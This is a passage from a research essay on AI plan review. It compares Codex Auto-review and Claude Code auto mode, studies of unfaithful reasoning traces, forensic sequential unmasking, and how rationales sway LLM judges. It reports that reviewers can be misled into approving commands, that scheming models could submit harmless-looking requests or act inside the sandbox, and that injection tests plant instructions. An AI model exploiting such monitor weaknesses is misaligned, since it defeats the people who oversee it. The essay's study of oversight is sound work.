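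More recent work gives stronger reasons for doubt. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked inside nine open models to estimate when each had settled on its answer, and compared that with when its written reasoning reached the answer. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches, the model's internal estimate had stopped changing while it went on writing apparent deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers essentially unchanged.

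So a page comparing options doesn't show that the model weighed them. In the database plan, the proposer might appear to consider keeping the old copy when it had already decided to delete it. But the study measures when the model decides, and a model can decide early and still give its true reasons afterwards, as people often do.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step, which avoided the difficulty of looking inside a model. They trained small models on correct worked solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid reasoning. More than half of these solutions had correct arithmetic and proper form but used the wrong quantities.

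A reviewer who checks only the proposer's arithmetic would miss errors of that kind, and they became more common as the problems moved away from the training examples. Yet a reviewer would most want to rely on the proposer's reasoning when a migration is unusual. Puduppully and colleagues draw a narrow conclusion, however. Invalid written reasoning doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and their experiments don't measure faithfulness. Their models are also tiny by current standards.

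Informed review can work even when the proposer's reasoning isn't perfectly faithful, but signs of trouble must appear more often in the reasoning behind bad plans than in the reasoning behind good ones. OpenAI's monitoring results suggest that they do. The research on faithfulness is mainly evidence against approving a plan because the reasoning behind it shows no signs of trouble.

### Codex Auto-review

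The automatic reviewer in Codex reads some of what the agent writes. Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the network. It must ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. Until April 2026 the request went to the user, unless the user had turned the restrictions off. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent decides.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer gets a compact transcript and the exact request. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. The reviewer can also make read-only checks to find missing context, although it rarely does. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning.

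| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible updates | Yes | No |
| Tool calls | Relevant ones | Yes |
| Tool outputs | Relevant ones | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Reviewer's own checks | Read-only, rare | None, but Claude Code supplies some facts |
| What triggers a review | A request to cross the sandbox boundary | Most actions other than lookups and edits inside the project |

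For the database plan, the Codex reviewer could see the connection log if the agent had opened it, and could look up the date of the last backup itself. Auto mode's classifier would see the command that opened the log but not its contents. The Codex design solves part of Christiano's problem by sharing the agent's evidence.

Its treatment of the agent's prose is harder to justify from the monitoring results. The reviewer reads the agent's messages to the user, which are likely to contain assurances, but not its hidden reasoning, where monitors found their most useful evidence. OpenAI's system for monitoring Astra for misconduct does cover the full record of Astra's work, including chains of thought.

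*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After a denial, the reviewer returns its reasons to the agent, which must find a safer approach or ask the user. The agent found another way in four of the seven cases. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, so the agent has fewer chances to rephrase a request until the reviewer accepts it.

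In the main tests, the Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved, and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. The 99.1% measures convenience more than accuracy, because users aren't a reliable standard, as Anthropic's study of paid testers showed. The reviewer and the users may both have approved some bad requests.

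Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Automated and human testers both found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. It also doesn't defend against a model that schemes against its users, since such a model could submit a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nothing triggers a review. They recommend chain-of-thought monitoring as an additional protection.

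### Why the published figures can't rank the two designs

Codex's 9.7% miss rate, compared with auto mode's 17%, is doubtful evidence that a reviewer does better when it sees more. If every request that users approved was harmless, the signal detection formulas give Codex's reviewer a d′ of about 3.7 and a c of about −0.5, and auto mode's a d′ of about 3.6 and a c of about −0.9. On these numbers, the two reviewers are about equally good at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, and Codex's is stricter.

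Even that comparison has little value, because the companies gave their reviewers different tests. OpenAI measured misses on synthetic cases and Anthropic on a small set of real ones, and nobody knows which set is harder. The companies also used different models as reviewers: OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, and Anthropic used Sonnet 4.6. Trębacz and colleagues report that more capable models did better in their tests at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted, so a difference between the products could come entirely from the models.

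What triggers a review also affects the error rates. The Codex reviewer reviews only the roughly 7% of actions that would leave the sandbox. Auto mode's classifier checks almost every shell command, including routine ones that Codex would run in the sandbox without a review. A reviewer that gets many easy, harmless requests will have a low false-rejection rate for that reason alone.

Anthropic has paid for a direct comparison of Claude Code and Codex, but it is about a different question. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's announcement that Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026. The test used 72 scenarios, which Anthropic hadn't seen, where someone plants malicious instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode.

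That result on planted instructions is impressive, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer should read the proposer's rationale. An attack can fail because the agent ignores the planted text, a separate filter warns the agent, or the reviewer blocks the action, and a test of the whole product doesn't separate these causes. A fair test would keep the reviewing model and the requests the same and change only whether the transcript includes the agent's updates. OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review, so outside researchers could run that test on Codex.

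## The case for staged disclosure: sequential unmasking in forensic science

A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene. But after seeing it, the examiner may start to find its features in the smudged parts of the crime-scene print. Forensic scientists developed sequential unmasking, in which the examiner receives information in a fixed order and writes down a judgment before receiving more. Staged disclosure applies the same idea to reviewing plans.

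### How the FBI identified the wrong man

After the Madrid train bombing, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) lists what could have misled them. They knew that a database search had picked out Mayfield's print as similar and that he was on an FBI watch list. They also compared the two prints side by side without first studying each alone. The examiners who verified the identification knew that a colleague had already made it.

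The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that confirmation bias played a role and that the side-by-side comparison probably encouraged circular reasoning. The verification is the part closest to plan review, because a second examiner who knows the first one's verdict is much like a reviewer who has read the proposer's conclusion. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite several studies in which such verifiers leaned towards agreeing.

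### Two small studies of experts

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested whether fingerprint experts would contradict their own earlier findings. They recruited five experts with a combined 85 years of experience, who agreed to be tested covertly at some point in the following year. For each expert, they found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real investigation in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

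A colleague then handed each expert a pair of prints that the expert had previously called a match, and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background story. Only one called the prints a match again. Three called them a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The study tested only five experts. If four changed their verdicts, the share of all experts who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The study also had no control group of experts who re-examined their old prints without hearing a story. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite another study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusions 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of five experts would change their minds by chance in about one in 2,000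 studies of this size, so ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation unless these prints were much harder than average.

Because all five pairs matched, the study can't show whether the story made the experts worse at telling matches from non-matches (a lower d′) or just more willing to say "no match" (a change in the criterion c).

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, looked at DNA evidence from a real gang rape case. One of the attackers had accepted a plea bargain and named other men, who denied taking part. State law required corroboration of his testimony, so the prosecution depended on the DNA. The original analysts, who knew about the case, concluded that they couldn't exclude one of the named men as a source of the DNA.

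Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts at one accredited government laboratory. They received the DNA profiles of the victim and three suspects, along with technical facts such as DNA concentration, but nothing about the plea bargain. Twelve excluded the man in question, four called the evidence inconclusive and only one agreed with the original analysts.

The 17 analysts followed the same guidelines and still disagreed, which is good evidence that reading a DNA mixture involves subjective judgment. It is weaker evidence of bias, because their conclusions are compared with a single verdict in a single case. If 1 analyst in 17 would reach that verdict without knowing the case details, a laboratory that handles hundreds of mixtures will produce some verdicts like it with no bias at all. Dror and Hampikian warn that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework.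 They also don't establish whether the man's DNA was in the mixture, so we can't tell from the study which analysts were right.

Both results involve difficult evidence. In earlier experiments by Dror's group, students were more likely to see a match when the prints came with an emotional story, but only when the prints were unclear. In the database plan, it is fairly clear whether the copying step works but not whether the old copy is safe to delete, so the proposer's reasons would probably sway the reviewer most on the deletion.

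A more recent paper, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how a machine's score influences people's judgment. Participants compared an unknown perpetrator's face with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned similarity score. They thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator when the score was high. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one as the perpetrator. Some might have done so without the scores, but the effect on perceived similarity is a reason to worry about an AI proposer that reports 95% confidence in its plan.

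### Sequential unmasking for DNA

Dan Krane, a biologist, and ten colleagues proposed a remedy in a 2008 letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. Forensic Bioinformatics' *Sequential Unmasking* reprints it with the objections and replies. The proposal concerns alleles, the variants of DNA that differ from person to person. A sample from a crime scene can contain the alleles of several people, and the test can fail to detect some of them. The steps are:

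1. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone and records which alleles are present, how many people contributed, and how likely it is that the test missed something.
2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be in the sample, such as the victim, and updates the written list for the unknown contributor.
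4. The laboratory calculates how common the people who would fit that list are in the population.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspects' profiles and compare them with the list.

The written list is the important part. If a suspect has an allele that the sample lacks, an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile can decide that the test must have missed it. With enough decisions like that, almost anyone would fit. An analyst who estimated beforehand how much the test had missed has much less freedom to do this.

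For a similar reason, analysts do the calculation before seeing the suspects' profiles. Dror and Hampikian describe an exercise in which laboratories received identical mixture data. The laboratories' estimates of the chance that a random person would fit ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion.

Krane and colleagues also proposed dividing the work between a case manager, who knows the full case and decides what to test and how, and an analyst, who receives only what the current step requires. According to CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much* (2019), a report by William Thompson for the US National Institute of Justice treats case managers and sequential unmasking as separate solutions. A case manager can permanently withhold information that has no bearing on the DNA, such as a confession, while sequential unmasking is for information the analyst will eventually need.

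### Limits on changing one's mind

Under the 2008 procedure, analysts could change their first reading as often as they liked after seeing the reference sample, provided they documented the changes. Seven researchers, several of whom had signed the earlier letter, thought this was too loose. They pointed out in *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson et al., 2015) that a documented change can still come from bias, and that the record only makes that possibility easier to see. Forbidding all changes would be too strict, because seeing the suspect's print sometimes helps an analyst notice a real oversight.

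Their version, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the same order but restricts revisions. They suggested several ways to do this. A laboratory could limit revisions to some proportion of the analysis, or let examiners add to their first reading but not delete anything from it.

In the form they explain at most length, the examiner rates confidence in each judgment before seeing the reference sample, for example with green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. An examiner can fairly easily justify changing a tentative judgment, but if they want to change one rated certain, the laboratory could call in another examiner for a blind review or refuse the change. If many ratings are low, several examiners can assess the evidence independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print.

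An FBI study cited in the 2015 letter is part of the case for limits. In one instance, an examiner saw the reference print, substantially changed their first analysis, and then made a wrong identification.

### Three grounds for ordering information

Pathologists and crime scene investigators often have no reference sample to compare with their evidence. Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended linear sequential unmasking to cover their work in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*. The expanded procedure is also meant to reduce noise, which is inconsistency between experts, or within one expert's judgments, that can occur even without bias.

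The examiner always starts with the evidence itself. The order of everything else depends on three properties:

- Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner towards a conclusion, and less biasing information comes first. *Operation makalu air crash*, a paper on identifying the victims of a plane crash, gives the example of asking a family whether the dead man had his upper right tooth extracted, which suggests the answer.
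- Objectivity is how little the meaning depends on who interprets the information. A photograph of a victim's teeth is usually more objective than a dentist's chart, so the photograph comes first.
- Relevance is how central the information is to the task. The materials in a victim's fillings matter more than a history of gum disease. Examiners should never receive information with no relevance.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these grounds into a worksheet. A case manager or examiner rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance, and information with low ratings comes first. These are some of the ratings they suggest:

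| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A suspect's sample for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's verdict on the same evidence | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The grounds can conflict. The suspect's sample, for example, is both essential and highly biasing, and staging is meant for information of that kind. The database rankings in the Mayfield case were another example. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest having a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The main analyst would judge the shuffled list, then see the rankings and give written reasons for any change in judgment.

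By the same reasoning, another examiner's verdict should play no part in a verifier's work. The proposer's claim that its plan is safe is such a verdict. The proposer's reasons for that claim are different if they contain facts the reviewer lacks.

### What happens in practice

The FBI now emphasises a linear approach, partly in response to the inspector general's findings, according to *Biased and Biasing*. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used linear sequential unmasking, though few had published accounts of how they did it. The published accounts include some by specialists in firearms, insects and bloodstains. The method is harder to apply at crime scenes, and *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on how investigators examine them, concludes that it remains unclear how to implement the expanded form there.

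Krane and colleagues claimed that sequential unmasking costs virtually nothing. That is plausible for a DNA laboratory that only has to change the order in which an analyst opens files. But the expanded form takes more staff time, because it needs someone to screen incoming information, a worksheet for each case and sometimes a second analyst. The records may have some value in court, since mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed such procedures.

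The evidence that unmasking in stages reduces errors is much thinner than the evidence that context causes them. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, discuss their preregistered experiment in which 308 lay participants used a standard scoring tool to estimate how likely a fictitious offender was to reoffend. One group received only the relevant facts, another also received irrelevant facts before using the tool, and a third received the irrelevant facts afterwards. The irrelevant facts biased the estimates equally whether they came early or late.

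This is a serious result for staged disclosure. After using the tool, participants learned the score it should have given, and they still moved away from that correct starting point.

Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who work on the expanded procedure, objected that it excludes irrelevant information altogether rather than just delaying it. They are right, but the objection defends the forensic procedure better than it defends staged disclosure of a rationale, where the reviewer eventually reads the assurances. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also pointed out that real experts never learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere note that they tested only the order of the information, not other parts of the procedure such as documenting changes. People who assess plans for a living might also do better than lay participants. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that the order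 of information is enough without some rule about revisions. Experiments in which people answer first and then see an AI's advice are closer to plan review.

### Objections from examiners

Some examiners resist sequential unmasking because they fear losing information they need to choose the right test. For example, the material a stain is on can determine how to extract the DNA. Krane and colleagues agreed that this information matters and left those choices to the case manager, who can supervise the testing until there is a profile to interpret. *Sequential Unmasking* (Houck, 2022) describes the procedure as an alternative to conventional blind testing, one that gives the scientist all the relevant information in an orderly way.

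This reply works when choosing a test and interpreting its result are separate jobs. At a crime scene they often aren't, because what investigators think happened affects where they look for evidence. This may be why the procedure is hard to use there.

Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, raised a different objection to the 2008 letter. He agreed bias was a danger but said nobody knew how common it was in DNA work, so laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had done any good. Krane and colleagues replied that expectations affect human judgment in many other fields, and that it would be a leap of faith to assume DNA analysts are immune.

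Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, then read the eight studies they had cited. Several had used students, and one, with 48 forensic science students, found no effect of context on how they read fingerprints. A study of 180 mental health experts found no statistically significant bias either. In a study of six fingerprint experts, the changes in judgment were mostly towards "no match". Ostrum thought that laboratories should understand the problem before trying to fix it, since a fix might make things worse.

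Krane and colleagues replied that experts in the fingerprint study moved away from an earlier match in 5 of 24 cases and from an earlier exclusion in 1 of 24. They argued that wrongly excluding a guilty person is also an error worth preventing. They also reported that the "students" in one handwriting study were fully trained, and that four of the twelve had qualified as experts in court. There, four of six examiners who received potentially biasing case information wrongly attributed forged cheques to the suspect, while all six in the other group correctly cleared their suspects. But the first group saw handwriting from one suspect and the second from three, so the case information may not explain all of the difference.

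Krane and colleagues concluded, "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." That advice is reasonable if the procedure costs almost nothing, but less so if it needs extra staff. How much observer effects matter was also still in dispute. A 2014 analysis of fingerprint casework had played down the danger, but *Do Observer Effects Matter* criticises it, partly because the method used to score cases appeared subjective.

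### The database plan in four stages

The following protocol is an untested illustration that applies the forensic procedure to the database plan. The user's request takes the place of the crime-scene sample, and the plan that of the suspect. Before seeing the plan, the reviewer writes down what an acceptable one must do, just as the DNA analyst writes down who could have contributed to the sample before seeing any suspect. A reviewer who reads the plan first might decide that "move" must have included deleting the original.

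| Stage | The reviewer receives | The reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Conditions for any plan: (A) every record arrives with its contents unchanged, (B) every program that uses the database keeps working, (C) no data disappears unless the user asked for that |
| 2 | The steps, with a plain description of what each one does | Block changes, copy and switch: acceptable, fairly sure. Compare record counts: too weak for A, certain. Delete the old copy: breaks C, certain |
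| 3 | The state of the systems, taken directly from the servers | Changes to any judgment, each with the fact that caused it |
| 4 | The proposer's reasons and stated confidence | Changes to any judgment, each with a fact that the reviewer has confirmed |

The three forensic grounds for ordering information would put the state of the systems before the plan's steps, since logs are objective and aren't written to persuade. The protocol shows the steps first because a server holds far too much information to read without knowing what the plan will affect.

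From stage 3 onwards, the reviewer keeps a log of changes:

| Stage | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The switch is acceptable only if the billing program moves too | The connection log shows the billing program on the old server on the first of each month |
| 4 | New condition: nobody can edit the old copy after the switch | The proposer warned that staff might edit the wrong copy, and the reviewer confirmed that staff accounts could still do so |
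| 4 | None to the deletion | The cost of keeping two copies is real but doesn't show that the user agreed to lose one |

The proposer's "95% sure that no records will be lost" doesn't change the reviewer's decision, because it isn't a fact about the servers. The reviewer approves the move but requires a more thorough comparison of the two copies, and nothing is deleted until the user agrees.

The protocol also borrows the 2015 limits on revision. The reviewer can change a judgment marked "fairly sure" after confirming a relevant fact. The reviewer can change a "certain" rejection to an approval only if a second reviewer who hasn't read the rationale agrees that the fact justifies the change.

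These limits matter because the last stage can also do harm. Suppose a reviewer at stage 3 rejects 80 of 100 bad plans and would approve the other 20. If admissions in the rationales expose 30% of those 20, the reviewer catches 6 more. But if the rationales also persuade the reviewer to approve more than 7.5% of the 80, more than 6 bad plans that had been rejected are now approved, and stopping at stage 3 would have been better. The limits should reduce the losses more than the gains, because an admission usually points to something the reviewer can check and an assurance often doesn't. A company could measure both effects by running the protocol on plans it already knows are bad and counting the changed verdicts in the log. It couldn't do this with informed review, which has no first verdict to compare.

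Staged disclosure is in some ways easier with AI reviewers than in forensic laboratories. Software can do the case manager's job without accidentally leaking anything. A company can also give stage 4 to a fresh copy of the reviewing model and compare its verdict with that of a copy that never saw the rationale, whereas a forensic examiner who has read a confession can't go back to judging the evidence without that knowledge.

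### Where the comparison with forensics breaks down

Nobody leaves a fingerprint at a scene to persuade an examiner, and a suspect can't change their print to fit what examiners look for. The proposer, however, writes the plan and chooses how to divide it into steps and how much detail to give, so the reviewer can encounter some of the proposer's argument at stage 2, before seeing any rationale. Having a separate program describe what each command does helps, but the proposer still chose the commands.

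A DNA analyst can read a sample without knowing why the police collected it, but a plan can be impossible to understand without its purpose. For example, blocking all changes to a customer database on a Friday night looks like an outage unless the reviewer knows that the records are being moved and must not change during the move. A reviewer who works through stages 1 to 3 without knowing the purposes will reject some good plans because they don't make sense to the reviewer, and probably more as proposers come up with plans the reviewer would never have thought of.

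The proposer could state a purpose for each step at stage 2. "Block changes so that no record is edited during the copy" is harmless because the reviewer can check whether the step does that. The reviewer can also check "Delete the old copy so that staff can't edit it by mistake", but that purpose is most of the proposer's argument for the deletion, so showing it reveals part of the case for the step.

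## How a rationale changes the verdicts of language-model judges

For informed review to work, rationales must help reviewers tell good plans from bad ones (a higher d′), not just make them more lenient (a lower c). In the best-controlled experiments on this, language models grade answers to questions, and accepting a wrong answer corresponds to approving a bad plan.

### Fourteen judges and the same answers

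Cai and colleagues built a benchmark called JUPE from 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen models that can read images then judged the answers. They saw the picture but no answer key, and chose one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

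Each judge saw every answer alone and also with several kinds of explanation. One was a plain justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote for the answer. Another was the chain of thought it had written while answering, and a third was a deliberately persuasive argument. These are the averages over the 14 judges:

| What the judge saw besides the picture and question | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
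|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| The answer and a plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The answer and the chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| The answer and a persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

With a plain justification, the miss rate rose from 57.6% to 70.3%, and the false-rejection rate fell by nearly as much. The criterion c dropped by 0.39 on average, a clear shift towards acceptance. The average d′ rose by 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to +0.26.

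That interval is wide for judges this weak. Applying the formulas to the average rates gives them a d′ of only about 0.5 without explanations, so explanations could have improved their discrimination a fair amount or made it worse. Any gain was too small to stop the judges from accepting many more wrong answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so it barely reflected this problem.

The explanations also changed verdicts that the judges had been sure about. Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added. Some of those reversals are ordinary inconsistency, but judges reversed only 10% of such verdicts when the added text was generic filler with no information about the picture.

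Persuasive arguments got no more wrong answers past the judges than plain, sincere justifications did. Cai and colleagues used 41 persuasion techniques and had three models rate how much rhetoric each technique produced. The ratings did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted. A company therefore couldn't protect its reviewer just by filtering out pushy language.

In another control, the explanation came from a different question. The judges became much stricter, rejecting 74.5% of the wrong answers but also 54.0% of the right ones. So they read explanations and notice when one doesn't support the answer. They are much worse at noticing when an explanation contradicts the picture. A proposer's reasons nearly always support its plan, so checking for that support, which these judges do well, would catch few bad plans.

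Persuasive arguments led judges to accept more wrong answers even on questions they could usually answer correctly. On 70 easier questions, the judges' own answers were right 93.2% of the time. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown alone and 77% of the same answers shown with persuasive arguments. Because all the proposed answers in this set were wrong, the results don't show whether the arguments changed the judges' threshold for accepting answers (c) or their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′).

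### What the extra leniency costs

Whether more lenience is bad depends on how common bad plans are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Let π be the share of plans that are bad. On JUPE's averages, a plain justification adds 12.7 points to the miss rate and takes 10.7 points off the false-rejection rate. Blind review then costs less than informed review when

π × 12.7 × (cost of a miss) > (1 − π) × 10.7 × (cost of a false rejection).

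Dividing both sides gives the cost ratio above which blind review is cheaper, 0.84 × (1 − π)/π:

| Share of plans that are bad | Blind review is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 83 false rejections |
| 5% | 16 false rejections |
| 20% | 3.4 false rejections |
| 50% | 0.84 false rejections |

For example, if 50 of 1,000 plans were bad, showing the justifications would let through about 6 more bad plans and save about 102 good ones from rejection, or 16 good plans saved for each extra bad one.

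In the database example, wrongly deleting the old copy cost $1 million, 100 times the $10,000 cost of keeping it for another month. At that ratio, blind review would be cheaper if more than about 0.8% of such deletions were bad. For a step that anyone can undo, the ratio might be close to 1, and the lenient reviewer would be cheaper unless nearly half of the plans were bad.

These rates come from questions about pictures and are only an illustration, so a plan reviewer's rates will probably differ. But the break-even point doesn't change much for a more skilled reviewer. The invented reviewer from the start, with a d′ of 2 and a c that fell from 0 to −0.5, has a break-even ratio of about 12 at π = 5%.

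The comparison also treats the judge's leniency as fixed, but a company can adjust it. If explanations only lower c, the company can get the same leniency from a blind judge by also approving the plans that judge labels "probably incorrect", so extra leniency is a poor reason to show a rationale. In principle, the company could also cancel the shift by telling an informed judge to be stricter, but when Cai and colleagues tried such instructions, the results varied from judge to judge.

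The averages hide large differences between judges. The table shows five of the fourteen, with the rejection rates before and after the judge saw a plain justification:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Cheaper option if 5% of plans are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7% → 27.1% | 60.7% → 23.8% | Blind, if a miss costs over 18 false rejections |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 27.1% | 9.5% → 8.3% | Blind, if a miss costs over 3 false rejections |
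| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% → 33.0% | 6.1% → 7.1% | Blind, at any costs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% → 67.7% | 9.5% → 10.7% | Informed, if a miss costs over 4 false rejections |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% → 38.5% | 22.6% → 16.7% | Informed, at any costs |

The last two judges, by contrast, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The results for individual judges are less reliable than the averages because, with 84 right answers, a single verdict changes the false-rejection rate by 1.2 points, which is the full difference for GPT-5.4 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

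The eight open-weight judges are fairly small models, and plain justifications cut their rejection of wrong answers by about 21 points on average. The average cut for the six proprietary judges was only about 1.5 points, because increases for the two exceptions nearly cancelled the cuts for the other four. The 12.7 in the formula therefore comes mostly from the small models.

### Reasoning that might contain evidence

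JUPE does not test the main benefit that advocates of informed review hope for, because its judges could see the picture and check everything in the explanations against it. When a judge reviews an answer to a factual question and can't look anything up, the judge may not know the right answer, and the proposer's reasoning might show that the proposer was guessing.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) drew 500 questions from each of four collections, two of factual questions and two of maths problems, and had a model write out its reasoning and an answer to each. A judge then saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning, and had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

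In one example, a model had to name a woman in a Green Day video. It put the song on the wrong album and then gave a coherent explanation based on that mistake. Tu and colleagues think such reasoning misleads weak judges because each step follows from the one before.

On Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B as proposer got only 23.2% of the answers right. When the judge was also Qwen3-8B, reading the proposer's reasoning reduced its agreement with the truth from 58.2% to 33.2%. Two stronger judges improved, DeepSeek-V3.1 from 63.4% to 76.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 75.8% to 84.0%, while GPT-4o stayed at 74.0%. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can, in some cases, use reasoning as evidence.

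That conclusion looks weaker once the figures are converted into the two error rates and then into d′ and c:

| Judge | What it saw | Agreement with the truth | Miss rate | False-rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer alone | 58.2% | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer and reasoning | 33.2% | 86% | 4% | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Answer alone | 63.4% | 45% | 9% | 1.5 | −0.6 |
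| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Answer and reasoning | 76.2% | 23% | 25% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer alone | 75.8% | 29% | 9% | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer and reasoning | 84.0% | 8% | 44% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

None of the three judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The strong judges became stricter, and because 77% of the answers were wrong, a stricter judge is right more often. If half of the answers had been right, Claude's accuracy would have dropped from about 81% to 74%.

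A judge may still be sensible to become stricter after reading the reasoning. If it reads several paragraphs of guesswork, it can infer that the proposer is often wrong and should be harder to convince. But it would also have to notice when the proposer is usually right. If 50 plans in 1,000 were bad and Claude judged them at the same rates, it would catch about 10 more bad plans with the reasoning than without it, and reject about 330 more good ones.

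The results were much worse with a stronger proposer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly, and all six judges that Tu and colleagues tested agreed with the truth far less often after reading its reasoning. Claude's agreement fell from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. Claude accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, and rejected 22% of the right ones, up from 8%, so its d′ fell from about 2.6 to 0.4.

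This is the most worrying result here for informed review, since a company's proposer is likely to be a strong model. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test that explanation. Such a large drop, measured on one set of 500 questions, should be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

Reasoning might be more useful when the judge can check each step on the page, as in arithmetic. On a set of school maths problems, DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning raised Claude's agreement with the correct verdicts from 58.6% to 87.6%, mainly because Claude rejected fewer right answers. But a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 95.6%, because only 22 answers were wrong. Claude accepted 3 of those 22 without the reasoning and 6 with it.

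A better test is a set of 140 answers to harder maths problems, half of them wrong. Five of six judges were less accurate when they read the reasoning. GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a weak judge, which improved from 52.9% to 63.6%.

Strong judges also responded to qualities of the reasoning that don't affect the answer. When Tu and colleagues added a few true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning, the share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%.

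### Reputation, framing and earlier verdicts

A rationale often contains more than reasons. The proposer might mention that an earlier check passed, or describe the reviewer's job in a way that favours approval. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied such cues with eight models that looked for security flaws in code. They kept the code the same and varied the reputation of the code's author (halo effect), the description of the task (framing effect) or the result of an earlier check (anchoring effect). Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming version.

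All eight models changed their verdicts. The average gap between the two versions, relative to the share of flaws a model found with neutral instructions, was 33.2% for the task description, 23.5% for the earlier check and 18.4% for the author's reputation.

Shahriar and colleagues could also count false alarms in C and C++ code, because they had 435 flawed and 435 harmless pieces of code. The shares of flawed and harmless code that models flagged moved almost exactly together, with the harmless share rising 0.994 percentage points for each extra point in the flawed share. Flagging corresponds to rejecting a plan, so the cues changed how strict the models were without making them better reviewers.

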